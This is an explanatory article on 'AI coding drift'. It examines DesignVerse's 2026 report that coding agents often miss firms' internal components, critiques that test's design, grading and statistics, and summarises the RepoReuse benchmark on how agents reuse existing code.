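# AI coding drift: the November 2026 report that coding agents miss firms' own code

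## The DesignVerse report and what it tested

Coding drift occurs when AI-generated code departs from a firm's existing components, architecture and rules. The term reached the technology press on 24 November 2026, when DesignVerse, a software company in Bucharest, published its *AI Coding Drift Report*, a test of AI coding agents on large, old business systems. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report the same day on the news site The Next Web. Agents given no added information about a firm used its own approved code in fewer than six in ten tasks. In the other tasks, they made up components or used public ones, and the firm's engineers had to fix the code.

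The Next Web gave its article two titles: the one on the page includes the main figure, and the one that appears when someone shares the link opens with "serious questions", in quotation marks. The phrase comes from Andrei Manolache, DesignVerse's chief executive and co-founder. Tătaru (2026), in *Instrumentele AI de programare fără contextul tehnic al companiei*, quoted his remark at length for StartupCafe, a Romanian business site. Manolache said firms buy AI coding tools because they expect faster and cheaper software, but many never count the time their developers spend checking, correcting and redoing code that does not fit existing systems. He said a firm that pays for AI to write code and then has to pay engineers to repair it should ask itself "serious questions" ("întrebări serioase") about the return on that investment.

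The questions are about money and are addressed to buyers of AI tools. They are also conditional. Counting how often agents pick the wrong component does not measure the cost of fixing those mistakes, and DesignVerse's figure for that, 5,600 engineering hours a year at one client, comes from a separate case.

### What DesignVerse sells

Manolache used to lead product design for Redwood, Oracle's design system for its business software. The other founder, Robert Dragutoiu, is an engineer with more than twenty years' experience, some of it on software for self-driving cars. In May 2026 they raised more than $5.5 million from Begin Capital, Gapminder VC, Underline Ventures and individual investors from Adobe, LSEG and UiPath, according to Tech.eu's *Romanian DesignVerse raises $5.5M to modernise legacy enterprise software* (2026). The company's annual recurring revenue was then a little above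 $1.1 million.

That revenue figure comes from DesignVerse's own press release, *AI startup supporting Europe’s air traffic management software upgrade raises $5.5m*, which also describes the company's best-known customer, EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. DesignVerse modernised a 15-year-old application for EUROCONTROL in a measured time of just over a month. The six months given for conventional methods is an estimate, because the work was never done that way.

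DesignVerse calls its product a context layer. The software supplies an AI model with company context, meaning information about a firm's code, architecture, rules and business documents, for the task at hand. *Un startup AI românesc atacă piața din SUA* (Grosereanu, 2026) gives examples of what this context can include, such as the firm's coding standards, security policies, compliance duties, rules for running critical systems, and how it structures its programming interfaces. For the American launch in August 2026, the company bundled the context layer with an extension for a popular code editor, a web application for editing software visually, and AI models that it fine-tunes (trains further) for each customer (ATC Network, *Technology deployed to upgrade EUROCONTROL's systems set for US takeoff*).

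In its sponsor's entry for Ai4, the Las Vegas conference where it made that launch, DesignVerse (2026) promised consistent work across teams, "eliminating drift and duplication". Three months later it published a measurement of drift in which its own product did well and two rivals did badly. DesignVerse designed the test and entered its own product, which is a good reason to examine the setup before the scores. The result may still be right, because vendors often know their problem better than anyone and have access to private code that academics rarely see.

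### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to finish a whole software task. Earlier tools, such as the first versions of GitHub's Copilot, mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software development happens, the code changes agents help with are larger than those humans write alone, and many of them add features or fix bugs.

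Suppose an engineer at a London bank asks an agent to build a screen that shows customers when a payment will arrive. For years the bank has had a routine for this called `next_settlement_day`, which its engineers wrote, tested and approved for all payment software. The routine is an internal component, which is any function, library or interface that a firm wrote or approved for its own use. (A function is a named piece of code that other code can call, a library is a collection of functions, and an interface is the set of calls through which one program uses another.) The engineer's request does not mention the routine.

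*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step what happens next in at least one product, OpenAI's Codex. The harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, a note on which folders it may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, finally, the engineer's request. The text then becomes a series of tokens, the units that a model reads and writes, often a few characters long.

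The model uses these to produce new tokens, which form either a closing message for the engineer or a request for a tool, such as a search for every file with "payment" in its name. For a tool request, the harness runs the search, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The next requests may be to open one of the files, then another, then to write some code and run the tests. Each result is also added to the end of the prompt. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request. The main product of the work is usually the changed files on the engineer's machine. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same process in a competing agent into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together.

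Two features of the loop matter for drift. Codex sends the model the whole conversation at every step, so anything the agent has learned about the bank has to be in that text. The text also has a maximum length, because it has to fit, along with the model's output, in the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, as Bolin points out, and so run out of room. When the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

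Everything the agent reads also stays in the prompt, which adds computation to each later call. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the tenth call takes in 20,000 tokens and the ten calls together take in 110,000. Codex reduces this computation by leaving the start of the prompt unchanged, so OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier results, but the text still takes up space in the context window.

The loop doesn't guarantee that the agent will find `next_settlement_day`. It will if a search matches the name, a file it opens calls the routine, or the standing instructions mention it. Otherwise, the model writes date-handling code based on its training data, which included a lot of public code and should not have included any of the bank's.

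### The codebases and the contestants

In a small project, a couple of searches would probably find the routine, but DesignVerse tested agents on large legacy codebases, old software systems still in use. Constantin reports that it used 15, each between 15 and 20 years old and more than a million lines long. At roughly ten tokens a line, a million lines is about ten million tokens, and an agent will read only a small part of that for any one task. The systems belong to organisations in aviation, banking, defence, software services and consultancy. A team of about 20 engineers maintains each system, and most of the code is in Ada, C++ or COBOL.

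All of the code is private, which is a strength of the design. Many public tests of coding agents use open-source projects, which may have been in a model's training data, so the model may know their components from memory. A defence contractor's Ada is much less likely to have been in that data. The choice of languages is a weakness, because it makes the sample unusual. Ada began as a language for the American military and survives mostly in aircraft, trains and weapons. COBOL dates from around 1960 and still runs a good deal of banking. There is far less public code in either than in Python or JavaScript, so models have had less to learn from. Results from these 15 systems may not apply to, for example, a three-year-old online shop written in tidy JavaScript.

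Three systems took part. DesignVerse describes two of them as among the most widely used coding agents and names them only as Agent A and Agent B. Both ran in their standard setup, with access to all the code files in the repository but no custom rules or added company context. This makes them unmanaged agents. In the Codex loop, an unmanaged agent would be one whose prompt contains no standing instructions from the firm. Manolache told The Next Web that most teams use agents this way. This is the chief executive's own estimate. It may be right, but how widely the results apply depends on it. If a bank's engineers have written one page of instructions for their agent that includes `next_settlement_day`, the agent is no longer unmanaged, and the scores of Agents A and B don't measure how it would perform.

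The third system tested was DesignVerse's own, which ran on the company's own model. Before each call to the model, it retrieved the relevant parts of the client's code, engineering documents and business documents. At the London bank, the prompt would ideally include the approved date routine and the document that requires engineers to use it.

The systems compared therefore differed in at least two ways, the model and the context. Manolache acknowledged this, telling Constantin that "this isn't a comparison of the same model with and without context" but one between the setup that engineering teams typically have today and an alternative built around context. Fine-tuning may be another difference. ATC Network lists models fine-tuned to each customer's architecture among the parts of DesignVerse's platform, and if the model in the test had been fine-tuned on the codebases in question, it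 could have learned about their components before the task began.

An experiment to isolate the effect of context would run Agent A twice on the same tasks, once on its own and once with the documents that DesignVerse's system fetched. Any gap between the two runs would then be due to the documents. DesignVerse's test cannot measure that gap. It can help a firm choose between a popular agent out of the box and DesignVerse's product, because it compares the two as complete packages. It is much less help to a firm that already pays for Agent A and is deciding whether to spend a month writing down its rules.

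DesignVerse counted a task as failed if the agent used an invented interface (a function or library that does not exist) or a public substitute (a publicly available library used where an internal component existed). For example, a payment screen that shows the correct date fails if the date comes from a public calendar library instead of the internal component. The company also gave agents the same task repeatedly to see how often the answer stayed the same, and compared the amount of code the agents analysed with the amount that engineers accepted.

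Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. The codebases are understandably private, and Agents A and B are anonymous, so readers don't know which products or versions were tested. New models arrive every few weeks, so a reader in December cannot tell whether the agent they use is the one DesignVerse tested or an earlier or later version.

### What counts as drift

Drift, as defined at the start, requires new AI-generated code and a standard that the firm had already set. This definition is wider than DesignVerse's scoring rule, which covers invented interfaces and public substitutes. For example, the bank's architecture might require every program to get payments data from a central service. If the agent's new screen reads the payments database directly, that is drift, even if every function in the new code is the bank's own. DesignVerse's rule would not flag it.

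Drift is also different from a bug, though the two often occur together. Suppose a customer sends a payment on Thursday 24 December 2026, to arrive on the next working day. Friday is Christmas Day, and because Boxing Day falls on a Saturday, England takes that holiday on Monday the 28th. The date routine, `next_settlement_day`, correctly returns Tuesday the 29th. An agent that misses the routine and writes its own code to skip only Saturdays and Sundays has caused drift, and its code also has a bug because it will give Christmas Day as the arrival date.

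If the agent instead uses a public library that includes the English holidays, the screen correctly shows Tuesday the 29th and every test passes. This is still drift, though any harm would come later. In 2023 Britain had an extra bank holiday for the coronation of Charles III. The next time that happens, the bank's engineers will correct their routine in one place, which will update every program that calls it. The new screen will keep giving the old answer until someone remembers that it uses a separate calendar. An agent can also produce a wrong answer without drift, for example by calling `next_settlement_day`, as the bank wants, but passing it the date the customer opened the account.

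Coding drift resembles architecture erosion, a term software engineers used long before coding agents existed. Architecture erosion is the gradual loss of a system's intended structure as people take shortcuts over the years. It describes a whole system over its lifetime, while coding drift describes a particular piece of generated code, and a reviewer can look for it on the day the agent writes the code. Drift that nobody catches can contribute to erosion. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI changes ‘who can contribute code’, says DesignVerse of its Mac app*, Manolache often raises the question of what happens once engineers no longer fully understand the systems they are responsible for. He said this is common among DesignVerse's clients and seldom dramatic, and that the signs include three separate solutions to a single problem and faults that surface late in testing.

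Coding drift is most likely to be confused with model drift, a different problem. Raza's *Model Drift* defines model drift as the decline in a model's performance when the data it receives in use no longer resembles the data it was trained on. For example, a bank's fraud detector trained on customers who paid in shops gets worse as those customers move online. Engineers look for model drift by comparing the two sets of data, and IBM's *What is model drift?* describes several statistical measures for doing so. One of them, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much of the data would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. These comparisons would not reveal coding drift, which requires neither the passage of time nor a change in the data, since a new model can miss the bank's `next_settlement_day` on its first day of use.

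Even within AI coding, "drift" has more than one meaning. In Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift* (2026), a designer of developer tools uses it for design decisions that an AI tool makes unasked and out of sight, between the prompt and the result. Drift in that sense is a departure from what the user wanted, while DesignVerse means a departure from what the firm already has. A public calendar library in the payment screen could count as drift in both senses, since nobody asked for it and the bank had its own.

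Tătaru reports that DesignVerse compares an agent without company context to a capable new employee who starts work without any induction. The comparison is fair up to a point. A new engineer at the bank might well use a public date library in the first week, and a colleague would point out the approved routine, probably only once. An unmanaged agent starts its next task without that correction unless someone has written it down where the agent will read it. The "fewer than six tasks in ten" result could be judged against how often engineers new to the same codebases find the firm's own components when they have the same tasks and nobody to ask.

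## Whether agents used the firm's own components

Constantin reports that the two unmanaged agents, A and B, used the firms' internal components 55% to 59% of the time, and DesignVerse's system used them 92% of the time. The range presumably runs from one agent's score to the other's. Agents A and B therefore failed to use the components in 41% to 45% of tasks, more than five times the 8% rate for DesignVerse's system.

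The low scores suggest that two popular agents, used out of the box on old business systems, miss the firm's own code in about two tasks out of five. That is worth knowing regardless of DesignVerse's commercial interest. DesignVerse's 92% score is meant to support the further claim that firms can fix the problem by giving agents company context, but that claim needs much more evidence than two percentages.

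### What DesignVerse counted as a failure

Constantin reports that an agent failed any DesignVerse task in which it used an invented interface or a public substitute. Some cases are easy to judge. A call to a function that the London bank doesn't have will not run, and a reviewer would send back a payment screen that used a public calendar instead of `next_settlement_day`.

An agent could write ten lines of its own code to skip weekends and bank holidays. The task would pass under the rule as worded, because the agent has called nothing that doesn't exist and brought in nothing public. But it hasn't used the bank's component, which is what the 55% to 59% is supposed to measure. Tătaru writes that the unmanaged agents turned more often to external alternatives or to new components ("componente noi"), so DesignVerse may have counted home-made versions as failures, though the phrase could equally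 refer to invented interfaces. If agents often write their own versions, the scores could change a lot depending on how DesignVerse counted them.

A system that is 15 to 20 years old also contains code that its owners would rather nobody used. Suppose the bank has a second date routine from 2009, `add_working_days`, which ignores the rule that moves a weekend bank holiday to the following Monday. The engineers have marked it as deprecated, so new code should not call it, but forty old programs still do. An agent that calls it passes because the routine is neither invented nor public, but some customers see the wrong date. If it were the bank's only date routine, an agent that used an up-to-date public library instead would fail, even though those customers would see the right date.

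The same conflict can arise over security. Suppose the bank's login code scrambles passwords with MD5, a method from the early 1990s. Modern hardware can test billions of guesses a second against it. An agent building a new login page picks a well-maintained public library with a modern method. The agent fails for not using the bank's code, although the bank's security team might well prefer its choice. The best response may be to stop and ask the engineer, which a pass-or-fail rule has no way to score.

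Sometimes the public component is better, for example a fast, heavily tested file parser that replaces one a bank employee wrote in 2008. Many firms would have approved the public parser by now, and an approved public library counts as one of the firm's own components. A grader needs the firm's current list of approved libraries, as well as a search of its code, to mark such a task correctly.

A firm can also have more than one internal component for the same job. This is probably common in the codebases DesignVerse tested, since Manolache often sees clients with three solutions to one problem. If the answer key accepts all three, an agent passes even when it picks the one that the bank's architects are trying to retire. If the key accepts only one, an agent can fail for using a component that half the bank's programs already use.

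Wrappers, small functions that mainly call another function, are usually harmless. If an agent writes one that calls `next_settlement_day` and turns the date into a sentence for the customer, the task should pass. But if the wrapper falls back on a public calendar whenever the bank's routine returns an error, a grader could reasonably pass or fail the task, because the screen uses the internal component for most payments and a public substitute for the rest.

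The score therefore depends on who decided which component was right. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the answer from a reference solution, so an agent should call the same existing functions as that solution. *ContextBench* (2026) compares the code that agents retrieve with a selection that people have checked. For DesignVerse's test, the best judges would be the engineers who maintain each system, who would be more convincing than DesignVerse's own staff. They would mark the code without knowing which agent wrote it.

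The index that DesignVerse's product searches would be the worst source for the answer key. A component missing from the index would not count as existing, so DesignVerse's system could never be marked wrong for overlooking it.

Even with a good answer key, the test is close to what the product does. Constantin reports that DesignVerse's context layer tells AI tools which libraries a firm has approved before they write any code. If those libraries are also the right answers, the test mostly measures whether a model follows a list in its prompt. This is a fair thing to test, since customers pay for it, and the system still failed 8% of tasks. But the scores of 92% with the list and 57% without it would be little help to a buyer who wants to know which system is better at finding code for itself.

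### Tasks and components

An agent passes or fails each task as a whole, and one wrong choice seems to be enough to fail. Suppose the payment screen needs two of the bank's components, the date routine and another that displays sums of money. If an agent has a 75% chance of finding each one, independently of the other, it passes 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of such tasks. An agent that passes about 57% of tasks could therefore be finding 75% of the components. With three components per task, the same agent would pass only 42%.

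The table works backwards from DesignVerse's task scores, with 57% as the middle of the range for the unmanaged agents.

| Internal components needed per task | Share an unmanaged agent would find | Share DesignVerse's system would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 92% |
| 2 | 75% | 96% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |
| 5 | 89% | 98% |

The gap between an unmanaged agent and DesignVerse's system shrinks from 35 percentage points with one component per task (57% against 92%) to about nine with five (89% against 98%). In every row, though, the unmanaged agent misses at least five times as many components as DesignVerse's system. Both descriptions are fair, but a manager who hears only the five-component figures will picture a different problem from one who hears only the one-component figures.

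In practice, finding one component often helps an agent find another. If both of the bank's routines are in the same file, an agent that opens it will probably see both, and the task score rises from 56% towards 75%. The calculation therefore gives the low end of the score for tasks of a given size, as long as finding one component never makes the other harder to find.

The unit matters most when someone compares DesignVerse's scores with other people's. Ma and colleagues count each function separately, and the best setup in their test called 75.7% of the existing functions it should have. At that rate, an agent would call both functions in about 57% of tasks that need two, so DesignVerse's 57% could come from an equally good agent. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that agents do far worse on private code than on public code.

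Counting tasks also makes the result depend on their size. Engineers who give an agent small tasks, each with one component to find, should see fewer failures than engineers who ask for a whole screen. The count also doesn't distinguish between missing a routine that pads text with spaces and missing the one that determines when customers get their money.

### Whether company context closed the gap

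Tătaru's article opens with a general lesson, that AI coding tools give better results when they have access to a company's own technical context. To draw that lesson from the scores, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The unmanaged agents really did miss suitable internal components more often than DesignVerse's system.
2. Company context caused the difference.
3. The same context would help other models, including those in the agents that firms already use.
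4. Other firms could supply context of similar quality for their own code.

The hard cases above cast doubt on the exact scores, but they would have to be very common to reverse a gap this large, so the unmanaged agents probably missed more. The scores cannot separate the effects of the model and the context because, as Manolache acknowledged to The Next Web, both changed together.

An experiment that could separate them has four cells: each model, with and without the context.

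| | Without company context | With company context |
|---|---|---|
| Model in Agent A or B | 55–59% | missing |
| DesignVerse's model | missing | 92% |

DesignVerse tested only two of the four combinations of model and context: Agent A's model without the context, and its own model with it. Its result is consistent with very different scores for the other two. If Agent A's model scored 90% with the context and DesignVerse's model scored 58% without it, context would explain nearly all of the difference, and a firm could keep Agent A and give it better documents. If those scores were 60% and 88%, the model would explain nearly all of it, and the documents would barely help Agent A. If both scores were 70%, each change on its own would add 13 points, and the two together would add nine points more than the sum of their separate effects.

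DesignVerse has raised a little over $6 million, by Grosereanu's account, which is far too little to train a general-purpose model from scratch that could compete with the large laboratories' best. So its model is probably weaker than theirs at general programming. If that were the only difference between the models, it would have lowered DesignVerse's score, and the true effect of context would be larger than 35 points.

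The most useful question a buyer could ask is whether DesignVerse fine-tuned its model on the 15 codebases. If it did, some of the benefit came from the training, which a firm can't copy by writing documents for Agent A. If it didn't, context is the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

The harness probably changed too, since DesignVerse retrieved material before each call to the model and the popular agents run their own loops. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared configurations of a single harness, using the same models. On 169 tasks, with the context window cut to 20,480 tokens, changing the configuration produced more complete solutions from every model tested, but the size of the gain differed by model. With ample room in the context window, results were close on two of three benchmarks. A fair four-cell experiment would therefore use one harness throughout, and context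 that adds 35 points for one model may add a different amount for another.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment much closer to the four-cell design. It tested two named agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each under several arrangements for supplying a context file, and found no clear effect. The files were ordinary ones, not written for the tasks, and the researchers leave open whether a fact that the agent could not work out for itself would help. The name of a bank's approved date routine may be such a fact. The null result doesn't refute DesignVerse, but it is a good reason not to assume a favorable result in the missing cell for Agents A and B.

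Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Isn't Memory*, tested an index of a codebase's structure that their company, SuperAGI, built for its coding agent, SuperCoder. They kept the model (Claude Opus 4.7) and the harness the same and switched the index on and off. SuperCoder solved 50.4% of tasks with the index and 41.9% without it. The index had a much larger effect on finding code. At least one correct file was among the first five the agent turned to in 84.5% of tasks with the index and 44.3% without it.

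The 40-point gain is measured against SuperCoder without its index, which was a weak baseline, perhaps because its designers had expected the index to be there. Bhola and colleagues also ran OpenCode, a rival agent that uses ordinary text search, on the same model. OpenCode had no index but reached a correct file in 75.3% of tasks. SuperCoder with its index did about nine points better, a difference small enough that chance could explain it.

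DesignVerse's model might do just as badly without the context it was built around. If the company published only that result, the gap between its model with and without context would probably look enormous, but a user of Agent A would still learn very little from it. The first result to ask for is how Agent A does with DesignVerse's documents.

### Preparation, sample size and grading

Agents A and B started on each codebase with no preparation, but someone had to collect the documents that DesignVerse's system used and make them searchable. How much work that took matters to the fourth premise. If it took an afternoon per codebase, 92% would be a very attractive score. If DesignVerse's engineers spent two months on each one, the fair comparison would be with Agent A after two months of work by the bank's own engineers.

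It also matters whether the preparation came before or after someone chose the tasks. If DesignVerse had already done similar work for these clients, its documents might contain finished solutions to the test tasks, or at least notes on which components to use. Bhola and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by cleaning the version history in each test environment and checking every run for leaked answers. The equivalent here would be to freeze DesignVerse's documents and then have the client's engineers write the tasks.

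Constantin calls the code's owners clients, and the sectors in the test overlap with those where DesignVerse already sells. According to Grosereanu, both include aviation and banking. A firm that buys a remedy for drift probably had more drift than most, which would make the unmanaged agents look worse than they would at an average firm. Its documents may also suit the product.

The precision of the percentages depends on the number of tasks. With 100 independent tasks per system, a score of 57% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. With 30 tasks, the margin is about 18 points, but even then a 35-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. Reliably distinguishing 55% from 59% would take roughly 1,200 tasks per agent, so these scores are not a sound basis for ranking Agent A against Agent B.

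Tasks from the same codebase are not independent, though. An agent may find nearly everything in a bank's code that has clear names and good comments, but fail repeatedly in an aviation system with cryptic names. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per codebase and r measures how similar results are within a codebase. With 20 tasks in each of 15 codebases and r = 0.2, the 300 tasks carry about as much information as 62 independent ones, and the margin of error around 57% is about 12 percentage points instead of six.

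The spread between codebases would matter to a buyer as much as the average. An agent could average 57% by scoring 57% everywhere, or by scoring 75% on ten systems and 21% on the other five. In the second case, most firms have a moderate problem, a few have a severe one, and each firm needs to know which group it resembles. It would also help to know on how many codebases DesignVerse's system beat Agent A. If it were no better than Agent A, the chance of it winning on all 15 would be about one in 33,000.

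Bias in grading is harder to quantify, but its effect is limited. A program can detect an invented interface by checking whether the function exists, but deciding whether an internal component would have done the same job as a public one takes judgement. If one task in ten were borderline, and a biased grader passed all of those for DesignVerse's system and failed all of them for its rivals, the bias would add at most ten points to the gap, leaving a real difference of at least 25. More than a third of the tasks would have to be borderline for bias to create the whole gap, which is unlikely, though less so in codebases full of deprecated and competing components.

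The missing names are a bigger problem. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) also uses companies' private code, but it names all eight combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted ten tasks eight times, and the scores include 95% confidence intervals. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 33.8% of tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16.2%. These scores measure finished work on only ten tasks, so they don't directly show how well agents use internal components. But if the same harness can score twice as high with a newer model, readers who learned that Agent A was Codex would still need to know the model and version.

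DesignVerse's interest in the result is more likely to have affected what the company chose to measure than the scores themselves. Its product most directly addresses the use of approved components, so a large lead on that measure was always likely. A test of whether the payment screen worked, or of how long an engineer took to accept it, might have shown a smaller gap. SuperAGI had a similar interest in its own index, but Bhola and colleagues named the model, published the comparison in which their lead was small, and released the results database with a record of every run they excluded. DesignVerse could do much of this without revealing any of its clients' code.

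### The case for testing a standard setup

Manolache reasonably answers the complaint that Agents A and B had no context by saying that most teams use agents in their standard setup. Specific Labs similarly runs each model in a native harness to reflect how engineers at large companies work. Medical researchers also distinguish between trials that isolate a drug's effect and trials that compare whole treatments as doctors give them, and a hospital can learn a lot from the second kind without knowing which part of the treatment caused the result.

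So if a firm has written no rules for its agent and its codebase is like those tested, it has some reason to expect far more use of its own components after buying DesignVerse's product. It doesn't matter to the firm whether the improvement comes from the model, the documents or the harness, because it would be buying all three.

A firm could also supply context without buying the product. An engineer at the bank could spend a morning writing a page that lists the approved components for dates, money, logging and passwords, and put it where Agent A will read it. DesignVerse's test did not include this option. The page might recover most of the 35 points or, if it works no better than ordinary context files did, hardly any.

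A buyer could find out with a small trial. The bank would pick 30 past tasks for which its engineers already know the right components, and run each one with Agent A alone, with Agent A plus the one-page list, and with DesignVerse's system. Engineers would then mark the results without knowing which setup produced them. Thirty tasks would be enough to confirm a 35-point gap, but not to detect a 10-point one.

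## An independent test of code reuse by agents

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Peking University, Fudan University and four other Chinese institutions published their results as a benchmark called RepoReuse. Unlike DesignVerse, which tested private code and included its own product, they tested public code, named the models and had no product in the comparison. They gave four AI models, each in two harnesses, 75 chains of five programming tasks, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The agents passed most of the tests, but often by rewriting functions that already existed.

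### Tasks that never name the answer

If an engineer's request mentions `next_settlement_day`, an agent can find that function with one text search. Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether agents find existing functions when nobody names them, so they started with the functions and built the tasks from them.

The researchers took five mature Python libraries, for uses such as scientific computing and drawing charts, and mapped which functions in each library call which others. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the map one call at a time and collected a small group of related functions from the library's undocumented internals. The same model wrote a request that described only the behaviour wanted, a reference solution that called the collected functions, and a set of test inputs. Running the reference solution on those inputs produced the expected outputs. Before accepting a task, a program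 checked that the reference solution passed every test, that an empty solution failed, and that the reference solution called the chosen functions. No person took part at any stage.

Each task in a chain, which Ma and colleagues call a turn, asks for three new functions in a new file. The agent starts every turn with no memory of the previous conversation, but the files it wrote, including any mistakes, stay in the repository (the folder that holds the project's code). From the second turn on, the reference solution calls an average of 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier turns. The request lists the agent's earlier functions and encourages the agent to reuse them. It never names the library's functions, although the standing instructions mention that useful modules may exist and ask the agent to "find and reuse them where it makes sense".

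Ma and colleagues also deleted each library's version history and test files, because either could reveal the answer. An agent at the London bank would normally have both, and a test file is one of the easier places to learn what a function does, so RepoReuse is probably harder than ordinary work in this respect.

### Reuse rate, recall and duplicated chains

A target is a function that the reference solution calls. Let T be the set of targets of one kind in one turn: either repository functions, which were in the library from the start, or the agent's own functions from earlier turns. Then:

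reuse rate = |{f in T : the new code calls f}| ÷ |T|

recall = |{f in T : the agent read at least one line of f during the turn}| ÷ |T|

The third measure applies to whole chains. Ma and colleagues count a target as re-implemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. They leave out Python's built-in functions and consider only targets that call at least three others. If C is the set of chains, then:

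duplicated-chain rate at turn t = |{c in C : c has a re-implementation in any turn from 1 to t}| ÷ |C|

In the paper's example, a turn has four targets, two from the repository and two that the agent wrote earlier. The agent calls one of each and rewrites the other two, so both reuse rates are 1/2. The rewritten code works, so the test pass rate is 100%.

Recall helps explain the misses. If the agent read both repository functions, repository recall is 2/2, and the agent rewrote a function it had already seen. If it read only the one it called, recall is 1/2, and it probably never found the other. If the missed function calls five helper functions and the agent's version calls four of them, the overlap is 80%, so the chain counts as duplicated from then on, however well the agent does in later turns.

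*Super Library Agent* (2026) uses "reuse rate" differently, for the share of eight applications that import a given shared function. A function that all eight import scores 100%, but that score doesn't measure whether an agent missed anything.

### What agents read and what they called

One harness was mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. The other was OpenCode, which has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

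| Harness and model | Repository functions reused | Own functions reused | Tests passed | Chains duplicated by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8% | 71.1% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 33.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 57.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 | 55.3% | 71.7% | 81.2% | 58.7% |
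| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 91.6% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 50.7% |

Even the best setup missed about a quarter of the repository functions, and the worst missed half. The model mattered more than the harness. Switching harnesses changed a model's reuse of repository functions by at most seven points, while the best and worst models in the same harness were 20 to 25 points apart.

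The averages hide large changes over the course of a chain. These figures are means across the eight setups:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository functions read (recall) | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Repository functions called (reuse rate) | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier functions called (reuse rate) | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a re-implementation | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read far less of the library as the chain went on, but they called almost as much of it. By turn 5 they must have called at least a quarter of the repository targets without opening the source during that turn. Ma and colleagues think the agents picked up these calls from their own earlier code. At the bank, an agent building a second payment screen might see `next_settlement_day` in the first one and use it again. Engineers often do this, and it usually works unless the new screen depends on a detail that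 didn't matter in the old one. The drop in reading is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it first appears.

By contrast, when the code was their own, agents in every setup read some or all of at least 98.9% of the earlier functions they should have used. Reuse still fell by about 15 points between turn 2 and turn 5.

In one chain, on the charting library seaborn, for example, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups` in turn 4. The function subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. Turn 5 asked for summaries of centred values by category, and the request listed the turn-4 function. The agent read the whole function, then rewrote the grouping and centring from scratch. Its new file had 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution, and passed all ten tests. DeepSeek's model still had the highest reuse rates in the study.

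The duplicated-chain rate in the last row of the table is cumulative, so it can only stay level or rise, and its rise doesn't show that agents duplicate more often as a chain gets longer. If every turn had an independent 13.8% chance of a re-implementation, 1 − 0.862⁵, or 52%, of chains would contain at least one after five turns. The observed figure is 50.8%, so the agents seem to have added duplicates at a fairly steady pace, in roughly one turn in seven. This is still a problem for whoever maintains the code, because the old copies stay while new ones are added.

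Ma and colleagues write that pass rates barely moved over the same five turns, although their tables give pass rates only as averages over whole chains. Reuse and correctness were somewhat related across models, with DeepSeek's model ranking first on both and Qwen's last. But in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3 passed exactly the same share of tests while their repository reuse differed by 7.5 points. A firm choosing between those two on test results alone would not see that difference.

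### Telling an agent about its earlier work

In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues compared three versions of the request that differed in what they included about earlier turns. They used only Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode and left the agent's earlier files in the repository each time. The first version had no notes. The second, which the main study also used, listed each earlier function's name, inputs, outputs and behaviour. The third included the complete source code of the earlier files.

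| Notes in the request | Own functions reused | Tests passed | Chains duplicated by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

The list more than doubled the agent's reuse of its own code, but the full source did not increase it. The full source may have made duplication somewhat worse. In each turn after the first, about 21% of the chains that were still free of duplicates gained one with the list, compared with 39% with no notes and 50% with the full source.

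The results don't establish that a short list works better than complete code, because the two notes also differed in their wording. The interface note began by saying that the repository already contained these modules, and it encouraged the agent to reuse them. The source note said only that the same harness had submitted these files in earlier rounds. All three versions included the general line about reusing code where it makes sense, so the interface note encouraged reuse a second time, and more specifically. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the list from the effect of the encouragement. Testing the full source with the same encouragement, and the list without it, would separate the two effects.

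The list also had a drawback. With no notes, the agent opened 27.7 files per turn, about twice as many as with the list, and reused more of the original library (58.9% of the repository functions, compared with 50.5% with the list). An agent that has a list of the payments team's functions may stop looking before it finds the accounts team's functions.

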